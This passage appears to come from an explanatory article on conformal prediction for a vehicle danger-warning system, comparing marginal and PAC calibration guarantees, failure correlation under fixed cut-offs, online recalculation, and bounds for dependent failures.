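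The marginal guarantee still limits the share of inputs that can have a high failure probability. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) derives this limit from Markov's inequality, which bounds how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average. At marginal level ε, for any share s, at least 1 − s of inputs have a failure probability of at most ε/s. With ε = 5% and s = 10%, at least 90% of inputs have a failure probability of at most 50%. If more than 10% of inputs had a failure probability above 50%, they alone would push the average above 10% × 50% = 5%.

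By the same formula, at least half of inputs have a failure probability of at most 10%, and at least 80% have one of at most 25%. The bound still allows one input in twenty to fail every time, so it is consistent with the impossibility proof.

A tighter bound is possible if failure probabilities vary little between inputs. Colombo estimated their variance at between 0.007 and 0.015 for several conformal methods on four datasets. With a variance of 0.01, Cantelli's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the average, lowers the limit on failure probability for 90% of inputs from 50% to 35%. The estimates use only a few neighbouring cases for each input, so some of that variance is probably sampling noise.

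These failure probabilities are still averages over calibration sets. Colombo also derives bounds for a fixed calibration set, but they are weaker and require i.i.d. data. With 1,000 calibration examples, the Markov version gives 95% confidence that at least 80% of inputs have a failure probability of at most 44%. The corresponding limit in the averaged version is 25%.

Once the calibration set is fixed, the warning system's response to a given input is also fixed, apart from random tie-breaking. The alert depends only on whether the forecast score is above the cut-off, so dangers with the same forecast either all trigger it or all go unannounced. A deployed system with a realised failure rate of 5% therefore misses the same 5% of dangers every time they occur.

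## Does the conformal guarantee need less data?

Dangerous examples are hard to collect, and conformal calibration seems to need very few of them. According to Luo and colleagues, a conformal guarantee with target ε needs on the order of 1/ε examples, while a statistical learning guarantee needs on the order of 1/ε². For a 5% target, their formulas give 20 examples for the conformal guarantee and 600 for the statistical learning guarantee at 95% confidence.

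The square comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when failures are rare. The exact binomial calculation needs about ln(1/δ)/ε examples, so both requirements grow as 1/ε. The table shows the fewest dangerous examples the engineers need to do better than an alert that always sounds. The last two columns assume 95% confidence.

| Target failure level | Conformal | PAC, exact binomial | PAC, Hoeffding |
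|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 1,497,867 |

The exact PAC requirement is about three times the conformal one at every target, because ln(1/δ) is about 3 when δ is 5%. Luo and colleagues are right that the conformal guarantee needs fewer examples, but the saving at this target is threefold, not thirtyfold as their comparison suggests.

The engineers put the cut-off at the highest calibration score in both cases, so even the factor of three does not come from a more efficient method. With 19 examples they can promise only an average failure rate of at most 5%, while with 59 they can also say, with 95% confidence, that their own system fails at most 5% of the time.

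### What 19 examples leave to chance

*Coverage* is the probability that a conformal prediction is right. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), which compares ways of predicting the states a machine can reach, points out that coverage varies from one calibration set to the next and meets its nominal level only on average. We can calculate exactly how much it varies for the warning system.

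Suppose the calibration scores are i.i.d. and continuous, so no two are equal. Each calibration example is outscored by some share of all dangerous situations. This share is below 0.05 if the example is among the top-scoring 5%, which happens with probability 5%. The same holds for any other threshold, so the shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of the scores.

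If the cut-off is the highest calibration score, the system misses exactly the dangers that score higher still. The realised failure rate p is therefore the smallest of the n numbers, and it exceeds a level x only if all n of them do:

P(p > x) = (1 − x)<sup>n</sup>.

Statisticians call this the Beta(1, n) distribution. Its mean is 1/(n + 1), in agreement with the rank count.

With 19 examples, the mean of p is 5%, but p has a 38% chance of exceeding 5% and a 14% chance of exceeding 10%. Half of all teams would get a system that misses fewer than 3.6% of dangers, and one team in twenty would get one that misses more than 14.6%. With 30 examples, the number in Luo and colleagues' opening question, the mean is 3.2% and the chance of exceeding 5% is 21%.

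If the engineers use the k-th highest score instead, p is the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers. It then has the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, whose density at x is proportional to x<sup>k−1</sup>(1 − x)<sup>n−k</sup> and whose mean is k/(n + 1). The rate p exceeds x if fewer than k of the calibration examples are among the top-scoring fraction x of dangers. The number of examples in that fraction has a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability x, so

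P(p > x) = P(Bin(n, x) ≤ k − 1).

The next table applies this formula. With a 5% target and about 50 dangerous examples, as in most of Luo and colleagues' experiments, their algorithm uses the second highest score.

| Examples | Cut-off | Average of p | Chance that p exceeds 5% | Chance that p exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest | 5% | 38% | 14% |
| 30 | Highest | 3.2% | 21% | 4.2% |
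| 50 | Second highest | 3.9% | 28% | 3.4% |
| 59 | Third highest | 5% | 43% | 5.7% |
| 999 | 50th highest | 5% | 48% | Under one in a million |
| 59 | Highest | 1.7% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

More data does not make a conformal system more likely to meet its target. As examples accumulate, the method lowers the cut-off to keep the average near 5%, and the chance that p exceeds 5% approaches one half. But the excess gets smaller. With 999 examples, p exceeds 6% only about 8% of the time. Blain, Thirion and Neuvial (2025) similarly observe in *False Coverage Proportion Control for Conformal Prediction* that the share of errors in a batch of predictions can fluctuate strongly around its controlled average.

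How much this matters depends on who relies on the guarantee. A regulator who oversaw hundreds of manufacturers, each with its own 19 examples, would find an average miss rate of 5%. A single manufacturer installs one cut-off in all its cars, so every customer has the same p, which has a 38% chance of being above the target.

### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

The engineers can control this risk while still using conformal prediction. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2018; conference version 2012), Vovk proved that split conformal prediction already has a PAC guarantee. The theorem holds the calibration set fixed and bounds the failure rate on new cases. Researchers call such a result training-conditional, calibration-conditional or sample-conditional.

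Write α for the marginal level at which the engineers run the conformal method, so that k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Vovk gives two conditions, and either is enough for p to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The simpler one comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

ε ≥ α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The sharper one keeps the binomial distribution:

P(Bin(n, ε) ≤ k − 1) ≤ δ.

Both require i.i.d. data, whereas the marginal guarantee needs only exchangeability. The binomial condition is sufficient even when scores can tie. If the scores are continuous, it is also necessary, because its left-hand side is then exactly the chance that p exceeds ε. This is why 58 examples cannot give 95% confidence in a 5% target.

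The same binomial probability appears in the Clopper–Pearson limit for a fixed rule that has missed k − 1 of n examples. Choosing a cut-off therefore takes as many examples as checking a fixed rule. For instance, setting the cut-off at the second highest score takes as many as checking a rule with one miss. Vovk notes that the result is close to Langford's limit for a classifier tested on held-out data. Langford's formula uses the number of errors observed, while Vovk's uses roughly the number expected at level α. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) states the identity that connects them. It equates binomial tail probabilities with those of a Beta distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson limits are quantiles of Beta distributions.

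In an appendix, Vovk shows how to derive the result from the older theory of tolerance regions. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) remark that many practitioners seem not to know the classical rule for picking the rank. They used the rule to calculate an upper bound on the cost of a robot's control policy in a chosen share of runs. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each with a new batch of 100 simulated runs, and the bound held at least as often as guaranteed.

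### A stricter cut-off or more examples

Engineers who already have plenty of data can get a PAC guarantee by making the cut-off stricter. Suppose they have 999 dangerous examples and want 95% confidence that p is at most 5%. A conformal method at level 5% would set the cut-off at the 50th highest score, but p would then exceed 5% almost half the time. The binomial condition lets them use the 39th highest. With Hoeffding's inequality, they would have to run the method at level 1.1% and use the 11th highest, which would cause more false alarms without strengthening the guarantee.

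Much of the newer theory tries to keep a simple formula while losing less than Hoeffding's inequality does. Vovk already gives one, which replaces the margin √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with

√(2α ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n.

The first term shrinks with α, and in the example the formula allows the 30th highest score.

Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), derives a similar margin from Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account:

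c + √(c² + 2α(1 − α) ln(1/δ)/n), where c = 4 ln(1/δ)/(3n).

This allows the 32nd highest score. Duchi's bound also needs far less data than Hoeffding's to certify any useful cut-off. The minimum is 160 examples for ε = δ = 5% and 799 for ε = 1%, so the requirement again grows as 1/ε.

| Method, with 999 examples | Cut-off | Average of p |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal at 5%, no PAC guarantee | 50th highest | 5.0% |
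| PAC, exact binomial | 39th highest | 3.9% |
| PAC, Duchi's margin | 32nd highest | 3.2% |
| PAC, Hoeffding | 11th highest | 1.1% |

A computer can evaluate the binomial condition instantly for a single cut-off, so there is little reason to use the approximations. Duchi's arguments are more valuable for their link to learning theory. One uses uniform convergence to bound the largest gap, over all possible cut-offs, between the miss rate on the calibration set and the true miss rate.

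The same approach works for cut-offs that vary with the input, where the binomial formula no longer applies. Duchi obtains bounds that hold for all d groups of inputs at once, with the calibration set fixed. The margin grows with the number of groups and is wider for rare groups. These results apply to split conformal prediction. Full conformal prediction has no such guarantee in general, because its predictions can depend too heavily on individual examples.

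Control engineers now use calibration-conditional guarantees routinely. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) computes regions that contain a machine's whole trajectory and states the coverage and confidence levels separately. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) also states both levels, for a controller that keeps a car at a safe distance. However, it uses the Hoeffding margin, which at (5%, 5%) requires about ten times as many examples as the binomial condition.

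### Converting one guarantee into the other

Each guarantee also implies a weaker version of the other, whatever method produced it. A PAC guarantee at (ε, δ) limits the marginal failure probability to ε + δ − εδ, or more simply to ε + δ. For a (5%, 5%) guarantee, the first limit is 9.75%, but if the engineers use the highest of 59 scores, the true marginal failure probability is 1/60, or 1.7%. The limit is pessimistic because a misleading calibration set usually leads to a failure rate a little above 5% and almost never to one near 100%.

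In the other direction, the engineers can apply Markov's inequality to calibration sets, as Colombo did to inputs. If the marginal failure probability is at most α, then

P(p > ε) ≤ α/ε.

A marginal guarantee at 5% therefore gives at least 50% confidence that p is at most 10%. For 95% confidence that p is at most 5%, the engineers need α = 5% × 5% = 0.25%, which requires 399 examples by the rank count.

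Both conversions require more examples than a direct calculation. A marginal guarantee of 5% takes 19 examples by counting ranks, but 112 through a PAC guarantee, even with the best choice of ε (about 4%) and δ (about 1%). A (5%, 5%) guarantee takes 59 examples by the exact binomial calculation and 399 through Markov's inequality. If the 399 examples are i.i.d. and the highest score is used as the threshold, the probability that the system's failure probability exceeds 5% is about one in a billion.

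Markov's inequality is so weak because it allows for a worst case in which p is zero for most calibration sets and just above ε for the rest. Under i.i.d. sampling, the Beta law rules out that case. However, the conversion does not use independence. It holds whenever the marginal guarantee does, so it also covers data that are only exchangeable.

### An urn with known contents

With exchangeable data, the engineers cannot do much better than Markov's inequality. Suppose an urn holds 20 balls numbered 1 to 20, where the numbers stand for forecast scores. The engineers draw 19 balls without replacement as the calibration set and use the highest number drawn as the cut-off. The last ball is the new danger. The draws are exchangeable, so the system misses the new danger with probability 1/20, as the conformal guarantee requires.

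But after 19 draws, anyone who knows what the urn held can name the last ball. If it is number 20, the system is certain to miss the new danger; otherwise it is certain to catch it. With the calibration set held fixed, the failure probability is therefore 100% in 5% of cases and 0 in the other 95%.

The calibration-conditional guarantee is much stronger under i.i.d. sampling than under exchangeability alone. With 19 i.i.d. examples, p exceeds 50% with a probability of two in a million. In the urn, p exceeds 50%, or any other level below 100%, with a probability of 5%. More generally, when n balls are drawn from an urn of n + 1, the probability of certain failure is 1/(n + 1). Exchangeability alone therefore cannot support a δ below 1/(n + 1) for this cut-off, for any target ε below 100%.

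A larger urn shows that 59 examples are no longer enough for a (5%, 5%) guarantee. Suppose the engineers draw 59 balls from an urn of 78. There is a 19/78, or 24%, chance that the highest ball is among the 19 left over. If it is, the next ball has at least a 1 in 19 (5.3%) chance of being above the cut-off. The system therefore has a 24% chance of exceeding its 5% target, compared with the 4.8% that the binomial formula gives. If 19 balls are always left over, the engineers have to draw at least 361 to bring that chance down to 5%, so the 399 from Markov's inequality is close to the smallest number that suffices for exchangeable data.

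Researchers create urns like these when they shuffle a fixed dataset and split it into calibration and test sets. Given that dataset, the test cases are the examples not chosen for calibration. The effect fades when the remaining pool is very large, because removing a few examples then hardly changes the pool.

### A dispute over safety certificates

In the calibration-conditional theorem, the data determine the cut-off. Safety engineers often have a different problem and need to infer the failure rate of a fixed system from a record of successes and failures. Coppola and Mazo argue that several robotics papers applied the theorem to this second problem and that the resulting guarantees are invalid. They name work by Vincent and colleagues, Lin and Bansal's *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), and a later paper by Chilakamarri,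 Feng and Bansal that uses the same framework.

Their main example has two calibration cases. To apply it to the warning system, suppose a fixed system misses an unknown fraction b of dangers, and the engineers test it on two. They score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, take the lower score as the cut-off, and predict that the next outcome will score no higher than that. If the system missed both dangers, the cut-off is 1 and the prediction is "catch or miss", which cannot be wrong. Otherwise, the cut-off is 0 and the prediction is "catch", which is wrong with probability b.

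For n = 2 and k = 2, the binomial condition gives δ = P(Bin(2, ε) ≤ 1) = 1 − ε². At ε = 90%, the theorem guarantees with 81% confidence that the prediction is wrong at most 90% of the time. If b is 95%, the prediction "catch" is wrong too often, so the method can meet its target only by predicting "catch or miss". It does so with probability 0.95² = 90.25%, above the guaranteed 81%. Here the guarantee holds only because the method often predicts "catch or miss", which rules out no outcome. Coppola and Mazo checked this with 50,000 simulated pairs at each of 99 targets.

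Coppola and Mazo conclude that the theorem guarantees the correctness of a set of predicted outcomes and cannot provide a confidence interval for b. Suppose now that the engineers see one catch and one miss, and the prediction is "catch". Reading the guarantee as a confidence interval would mean concluding with 81% confidence that b is at most 90%. Coppola and Mazo call this clearly false, because b is 95% and the interval from 0 to 90% never contains it.

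That conclusion goes too far. Suppose the engineers announce "b is at most 90%" whenever the prediction is "catch", and make no claim when it is "catch or miss". If b is at most 90%, they are never wrong. If b is larger, they are wrong unless the system missed both dangers, so their probability of being wrong is 1 − b², which is less than 19%. The announcement is therefore wrong less than 19% of the time whatever b is, which is all that 81% confidence means. Any confidence interval can exclude the true value, so one case in which it does isn't a refutation. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for one miss in two trials, at 81% confidence, is also exactly 90%.

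Coppola and Mazo correctly identify an error in Lin and Bansal, who used a neural network to mark which starting positions of three moving vehicles are safe. Lin and Bansal simulated 3,684,118 positions from the marked region and found that 731 of them were unsafe. Their Theorem 3 states that the safe fraction of the region has a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1, where N is the number of simulations and k the number of unsafe ones. But the safe fraction of a fixed region does not vary from sample to sample. The Beta law requires engineers to choose the rank in advance and take the cut-off from the data. Lin and Bansal instead fix the cut-off at the line between safe and unsafe, so their rank depends on the data, and Vovk's theorem does not cover that case.

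The error does not affect the number Lin and Bansal report. They use their Beta distribution to derive a lower limit on the safe fraction, 99.979% with 90% confidence. Their final formula is the Clopper–Pearson formula, which is valid for a fixed region without conformal prediction.

Vincent and colleagues prove the formula directly, and their argument shows why it is safe to insert the observed number of failures. Suppose the true failure rate is b, and let j be the largest number of failures for which the upper limit would fall below b. The limit is wrong only if the engineers see j or fewer failures, which has probability less than δ by the definition of the limit. They don't mention prediction sets in the proof, and they bring in conformal prediction only in a closing remark, where they observe that applying it to yes-or-no outcomes gives the same limit. Coppola and Mazo say they have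 disproved this claim, but the rule for announcements in the two-case example agrees with it.

Neither Vincent and colleagues nor Lin and Bansal appear to have replied in print. Coppola and Mazo published their note in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in February 2025, and in its abstract for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference they still say that this use of conformal prediction gives no valid safety guarantee. They recommend the traditional binomial methods for certifying a fixed system, which is sound advice because those methods reach the same limit with a shorter proof. They leave open whether some other form of conformal prediction could work.

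## Are conformal failures independent when all the data are exchangeable?

The conformal guarantee allows any dependence among the test cases. Suppose now that the n calibration cases and the N test cases together form one exchangeable sequence, with no two scores equal. Failures are then independent if the engineers recalculate the cut-off after every case. If they set one cut-off and keep it, failures are positively correlated, even with i.i.d. data.

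### One cut-off for every test case

With 19 calibration examples and the cut-off at the highest score, the system misses the first new danger with probability 1/20. If it does, the missed danger has the highest of the 20 scores seen so far, and the cut-off is the second highest. These 20 scores leave 21 gaps (counting the ends), and the next score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Two of the gaps are above the cut-off, so the system misses the second danger with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. If it had caught the first danger, only one gap would be above the cut-off, and the probability would be 1/21, or 4.8%.

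The first miss is evidence that the cut-off is too lax. The same cut-off applies to both situations, so a second miss becomes more likely, even though the first does not affect the second situation. The system misses both dangers with probability 1/20 × 2/21, or 0.48%, nearly twice the 0.25% for independent failures.

The same count works for a cut-off at the k-th highest score. If the system has missed j of the first m dangers, k + j of the n + m + 1 gaps are above the cut-off, so

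P(next danger missed) = (k + j)/(n + m + 1).

This rule describes a Pólya urn, which starts with k red balls and n + 1 − k white ones. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Drawing a red ball represents a miss, so each miss makes later misses more likely.

Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence of N cases gives a result that depends on the number of misses, s, but not on their order. The number of misses S therefore has the distribution

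P(S = s) = C(N, s) × [k(k + 1)⋯(k + s − 1)] × [(n + 1 − k)⋯(n − k + N − s)] / [(n + 1)⋯(n + N)],

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose which s cases are the misses, and an empty bracket counts as 1. This is the beta-binomial distribution. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, proved the law by induction, assuming only exchangeability and no ties. The paper counts correct predictions instead of failures, and it remarks that these are dependent even for i.i.d. data because they all use the same calibration score as their cut-off.

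Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, extended the result from misses to the full ranks of the test cases. Their urn has n + 1 colours, one for each interval formed by the n calibration scores. The ranks have the same joint distribution whatever the data distribution. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that anyone can therefore simulate them with uniform random numbers. An engineer could study the likely number of missed alerts this way before collecting any data.

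### Why a correlation of 0.048 matters

Write p̄ for the marginal failure probability, k/(n + 1). The probability that two given cases both fail is p̄(k + 1)/(n + 2). Subtracting p̄² gives their covariance, p̄(1 − p̄)/(n + 2), and dividing by the variance of one failure indicator, p̄(1 − p̄), gives their correlation:

1/(n + 2).

The correlation depends only on the size of the calibration set. With 19 examples it is 1/21, or 0.048, which looks negligible.

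For a driver who meets four dangers, it nearly is. A fleet that meets 1,000 has 499,500 pairs of cases, and each pair adds a little to the variance of the total:

Var(S) = Np̄(1 − p̄) × [1 + (N − 1)/(n + 2)].

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent failures. With 19 examples, the bracket equals 1.14 for four cases and 48.6 for 1,000. The standard deviation of the number of misses in 1,000 cases is therefore 48, compared with 6.9 if failures were independent. The next table compares cut-offs that all have a marginal failure probability of 5%, so each has 50 expected misses in 1,000 cases.

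| Calibration examples and cut-off | Correlation between two failures | Standard deviation of misses in 1,000 cases | Chance of 100 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19, highest score | 0.048 | 48 | 14% |
| 59, third highest | 0.016 | 29 | 6% |
| 999, 50th highest | 0.001 | 9.7 | About one in 100,000 |
| Independent failures at 5% | 0 | 6.9 | Under one in a billion |

Dependence also makes good outcomes more probable. With 19 examples, the fleet has a 19% chance of 10 or fewer misses, which would be practically impossible if failures were independent.

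For i.i.d. data, the variance of the failure rate has two sources, which *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) describes as the random draw of the calibration sample and the additional randomness of a finite test set. In the table, the calibration draw accounts for 98% of the variance with 19 calibration examples and half of it with 999. More test cases reduce only the variance from the test set. If the engineers calibrated on 19 examples, the standard deviation of the fleet's failure rate stays above 4.7 percentage points however long the fleet drives.

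Only more calibration data can reduce how far the long-run rate is likely to be from its target. Marques F. calculates that the engineers need 1,806 calibration examples to have a 95% probability that a nominal 5% long-run rate lies between 4% and 6%.

The exact law also lets the engineers bound the number of misses. With 999 calibration examples and a 5% target fixed in advance, there is at least a 95% probability of no more than 67 misses in the next 1,000 dangers. Gazin and colleagues derive a bound that holds for all targets at once, so the engineers could choose the target after seeing how each one performs. This bound is much looser for rare failures because, like Hoeffding's inequality, it has the same margin for rare failures as for common ones. In this example the margin is about 6.8 percentage points, so the bound allows 118 misses at a 5% target.

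*When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* (2025) addresses the problem of the shared cut-off directly. It adds a Hoeffding margin of 0.02 to a test based on 5,000 calibration images, which gives about 98% confidence that the same set can be used for all new images. This confidence is about the calibration data and corresponds to a δ of about 2%.

### Recalculating after every case

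In online prediction, each case joins the comparison set as soon as its outcome is known. The original theory of conformal prediction used this arrangement, which eliminates the correlation between failures.

With the same 19 examples, the system misses the 20th danger if that danger scores higher than all of them. That score then joins the comparison set and becomes the new cut-off, so the system misses the 21st danger only if that one scores higher still. The probability of this is 1/21, the same as if the system had caught the 20th danger. Under the old cut-off, the probability after a miss would be 2/21, so raising the cut-off exactly offsets the increase in risk.

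The general proof, which Angelopoulos and colleagues give in full, works backwards through the cases. Suppose we know the first t scores but not their order, and every later score in order. By exchangeability, each of the first t scores is equally likely to belong to case t, so the rank of case t is still uniform between 1 and t. But we already know the ranks of all later cases, because the order of the first t scores doesn't affect them. The later ranks therefore give no information about the rank of case t. This holds for every t, so all the ranks are independent, and so are the failures.

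The failure probability is not exactly 5% at every step, because the system can only stay silent for a whole number of ranks. The probability is 1/39, or 2.6%, at the 39th danger and 2/40, or 5%, at the 40th. A smoothed predictor uses a random number to make it exactly 5% at every step. At the 21st danger, it always stays silent if the new score is the highest and stays silent 5% of the time if the score is the second highest, so the failure probability is (1 + 0.05)/21 = 5%. The same random number breaks ties, which could otherwise make the failures dependent. Gammerman and Vovk state the theorem that a smoothed predictor's online errors are independent, each with probability exactly ε, when the examples are i.i.d.

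If a fleet started with 19 examples and updated a smoothed predictor after each of its next 1,000 dangers, its number of misses would thus have a standard deviation of 6.9 instead of 48, and its failure rate would converge to 5%. Gammerman and Vovk show this convergence on 9,298 handwritten digits, where about 2.5% of the predictions were wrong at a target of 2.5%. They had shuffled the digits beforehand, which guaranteed that the order was exchangeable.

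Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2009), in *On-line Predictive Linear Regression*, call a predictor weakly valid if each error has probability ε and strongly valid if the errors are also independent. They stress that weak validity alone does not guarantee a long-run frequency of errors near ε, as the fixed cut-off shows. They also proved that the textbook prediction intervals of linear regression are strongly valid when recalculated online. Nobody had noticed this before the research that led to the 2005 book on conformal prediction.

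Independence here means that the record of past failures does not help to predict the next one, though the actual scores might. If the current cut-off were too low, someone who knew the distribution of scores could see this and would expect more than 5% of the next dangers to exceed it. The 5% failure rate is still an average over calibration data at each step, but poor initial calibration data no longer affect every later case in the same way.

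### What the online theorem requires

In the pure online setting, the outcome of each case has to arrive before the next prediction. Gammerman and Vovk admit that this makes the setting questionable in practice. For example, a mail sorting centre doesn't need a machine to read postcodes if a person has to read every one to check it.

A weaker result holds when outcomes are late or incomplete. If outcomes arrive only after cases n<sub>1</sub>, n<sub>2</sub>, n<sub>3</sub> and so on, the error rate of a smoothed predictor still converges to ε in probability if and only if the ratio of each number to the one before tends to 1. Feedback on every tenth case meets this condition, but feedback only after cases 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on does not, because the ratio stays at 2. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that cannot track every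 pending prediction, so some outcomes are permanently lost. Its method selects which predictions to track and is designed to keep long-run risk near the target, which is a weaker goal than making failures independent.

The warning system poses a harder problem, because a driver who brakes after an alert removes the evidence that the situation was dangerous. If the engineers could confirm only the dangers that the system missed, they would add only scores above the cut-off to the calibration data. The cut-off would keep rising, causing more and more false alarms. To prevent this, they would need another way to judge the situations in which the alert sounded, such as simulating what would have happened if the driver had not braked.

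The scoring must also treat all earlier cases alike, whatever their order. A fixed forecasting model meets this condition, and updating the cut-off then means adding one number to a list. A model that keeps learning from the stream usually depends on the order of its training examples, so the theorem does not cover it. Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, score each new case with the current model before using it for training. They prove that, for exchangeable data, each prediction fails with probability at most 2α, where α is the nominal level, however the model changes. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 5% therefore requires a nominal level of 2.5%. The guarantee applies to each prediction separately and does not establish that failures are independent.

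Other recent work deals with engineers who keep adding examples and choose when to stop. If they release the system as soon as false alarms look rare enough, they will tend to stop when the cut-off happens to be low, and the next danger is then more than 5% likely to exceed it. A decision based only on the record of failures would do no harm, since a smoothed predictor's next failure is independent of that record. Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, construct predictions that keep their expected coverage at any time the analyst chooses, even one that depends on the data. According to *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026), they do this with a more conservative cut-off. That paper itself bounds averages of the failure rate up to the stopping time. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) fixes the calibration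 data and controls the failure rates of the whole sequence of predictors as the data grow.

### The component that all cases share

De Finetti's theorem gives a general explanation of the correlation under a fixed cut-off. It shows that every infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. A random quantity θ is drawn once for the whole sequence, and given θ, the outcomes are independent and each equals 1 with probability θ.

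The earlier example of two cut-offs, with failure rates of 1% and 9%, is a mixture of this kind. Failures are independent given the cut-off, but when the cut-off is unknown, one failure raises the probability that it is the lax one from 50% to 90%, and so raises the probability of another failure from 5% to 8.2%.

For conformal prediction with a fixed cut-off, θ is the long-run failure rate. Marques F. used de Finetti's theorem to show that θ follows the Beta law whenever the sequence is exchangeable and the scores have no ties. If the data are i.i.d., θ is p, the realised failure rate, and the failures are independent once the calibration set is fixed.

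If the data are only exchangeable, θ may also depend on something that the calibration set does not fully reveal. Suppose a manufacturer picks one of two camera models at random and fits it to every car, including those that supply the calibration data. All the scores then depend on which camera was picked, so they are not independent of each other. Yet the number of misses has the same beta-binomial distribution as before. This is because, as Gazin and colleagues explain, the misses depend only on the ranks of the scores, and exchangeability makes every ranking equally probable, just as it is for i.i.d. scores. A poor camera affects the calibration scores as much as the test scores, so the cut-off already allows for it.

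This also makes the 59-example calculation valid for some exchangeable data. With the cut-off at the highest of 59 scores, θ exceeds 5% with probability 4.8%, exactly as in the i.i.d. case. The calculation failed for the earlier urns, which held finitely many balls. Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020) remark in *Conformal Prediction* that the difference between exchangeable and i.i.d. data almost disappears in the online setting, where sequences have no fixed end.

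De Finetti's theorem can fail for finite sequences. Suppose an urn holds 21 numbered balls and the engineers draw 19 for calibration. If one of the two remaining balls is above the cut-off and the other is below it, exactly one of the next two draws will be a miss, so the two outcomes are dependent even with the calibration set fixed. Averaged over calibration sets, their correlation is still 1/21.

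Conformal prediction therefore does not inherently produce correlated failures. The same ranking method gives independent failures when the engineers update the cut-off after every case. A cut-off with a PAC guarantee produces the same correlation as any other fixed cut-off, 1/61 for the highest of 59 scores, if the probability averages over calibration sets. Luo and colleagues describe failures under the statistical learning guarantee as i.i.d., but they hold the calibration set fixed. With i.i.d. data, a conformal system's failures are also independent when the calibration set is held fixed. Failures can cluster more than the beta-binomial law allows only if the test cases share something that the calibration cases lack, such as the parked lorry that hides a cyclist throughout one scene.

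## How many failures can a run of dependent cases contain?

A parked lorry that hides a cyclist throughout a scene can make the missed alerts in that scene dependent, and the beta-binomial formula then no longer gives the distribution of their number. If we know only that each of N test cases fails with probability at most ε, we can still bound the expected number of failures and the probability of a large number of them, however the cases depend on one another. These bounds are weak, but tightening them requires further assumptions.

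### Bounds that need no independence

Let S be the number of failures, F<sub>1</sub> + … + F<sub>N</sub>. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even if the terms are dependent, and the expected value of a failure indicator is the probability of failure. Therefore

E(S) ≤ Nε.

Markov's inequality gives a bound on the probability of k or more failures. The quantity S/k is at least 1 when k or more cases fail, and it is never negative. The probability of k or more failures therefore cannot exceed the expected value of S/k:

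P(S ≥ k) ≤ Nε/k.

With k = 1 this becomes the union bound, which limits the probability of any failure at all to Nε.

A simple joint distribution attains these bounds. Suppose that with probability Nε/k, exactly k randomly chosen cases out of the N fail, and that otherwise none do. Each case then fails with probability Nε/k × k/N = ε, as the guarantee allows, and the probability of k or more failures is Nε/k. This requires k to be at least Nε. For smaller k the bound is above 100%, and some joint distributions make k or more failures certain.

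Statisticians have long used the same argument to combine dependent tests of one hypothesis. If an analyst runs 20 tests at the 2.5% level and rejects the hypothesis when at least ten of them reject it, the probability of a false rejection is at most 20 × 2.5% ÷ 10 = 5%. *Exact grid-free confidence-region computation from dependent p-value functions under arbitrary dependence* (Lin, 2026) traces this rule to a 1978 paper by Rüger.

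The bound can be tighter if some cases are known to be safer than others. *Extremal Probability Bounds in Combinatorial Optimization* (Padmanabhan, Ahipasaoglu and colleagues, 2021) quotes a formula that sets aside some of the riskiest cases, assumes they all fail, and applies Markov's inequality to the rest. Suppose a system misses one danger with probability 50% and each of 19 others with probability 1%. Markov's inequality applied to all 20 limits the probability of two or more misses to 34.5%. But two misses must include at least one of the 19 safer cases, which has a probability of at most 19%, and this is the best possible bound.

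Dependence can also make a majority vote among redundant systems less reliable than a single system. Suppose a car has three warning systems, each of which misses 5% of dangers, and alerts the driver when at least two of them detect a danger. If the systems err independently, the majority misses 0.7% of dangers. Without independence, it can miss 3 × 5% ÷ 2 = 7.5%. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the worst case for such votes, in which either every system is right or a bare majority is wrong. As the number of systems grows, the majority's error rate can approach twice that of a single system.

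### Twenty dangers at 5%

Suppose a driver meets 20 dangers and the system misses each with probability 5%. The expected number of misses is one, whether or not the misses are independent. The table compares four ways the misses might be related.

| Relation between the misses | At least one miss | At least two | Expected misses after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical: all 20 or none | 5% | 5% | 0.95 |
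| A random pair or none | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Independent | 64% | 26% | 0.36 |
| Mutually exclusive: never two | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The first row applies to a scene in which the forecast score never changes. The last row would apply if the forecasting software restarted once in every run, at one of the 20 dangers chosen at random, and missed only that danger, so that every driver experienced exactly one miss.

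The first and last columns of figures always add up to one, because the expected number of misses is the probability of a first miss plus the expected number after it:

E(S) = P(S ≥ 1) + E(max(S − 1, 0)).

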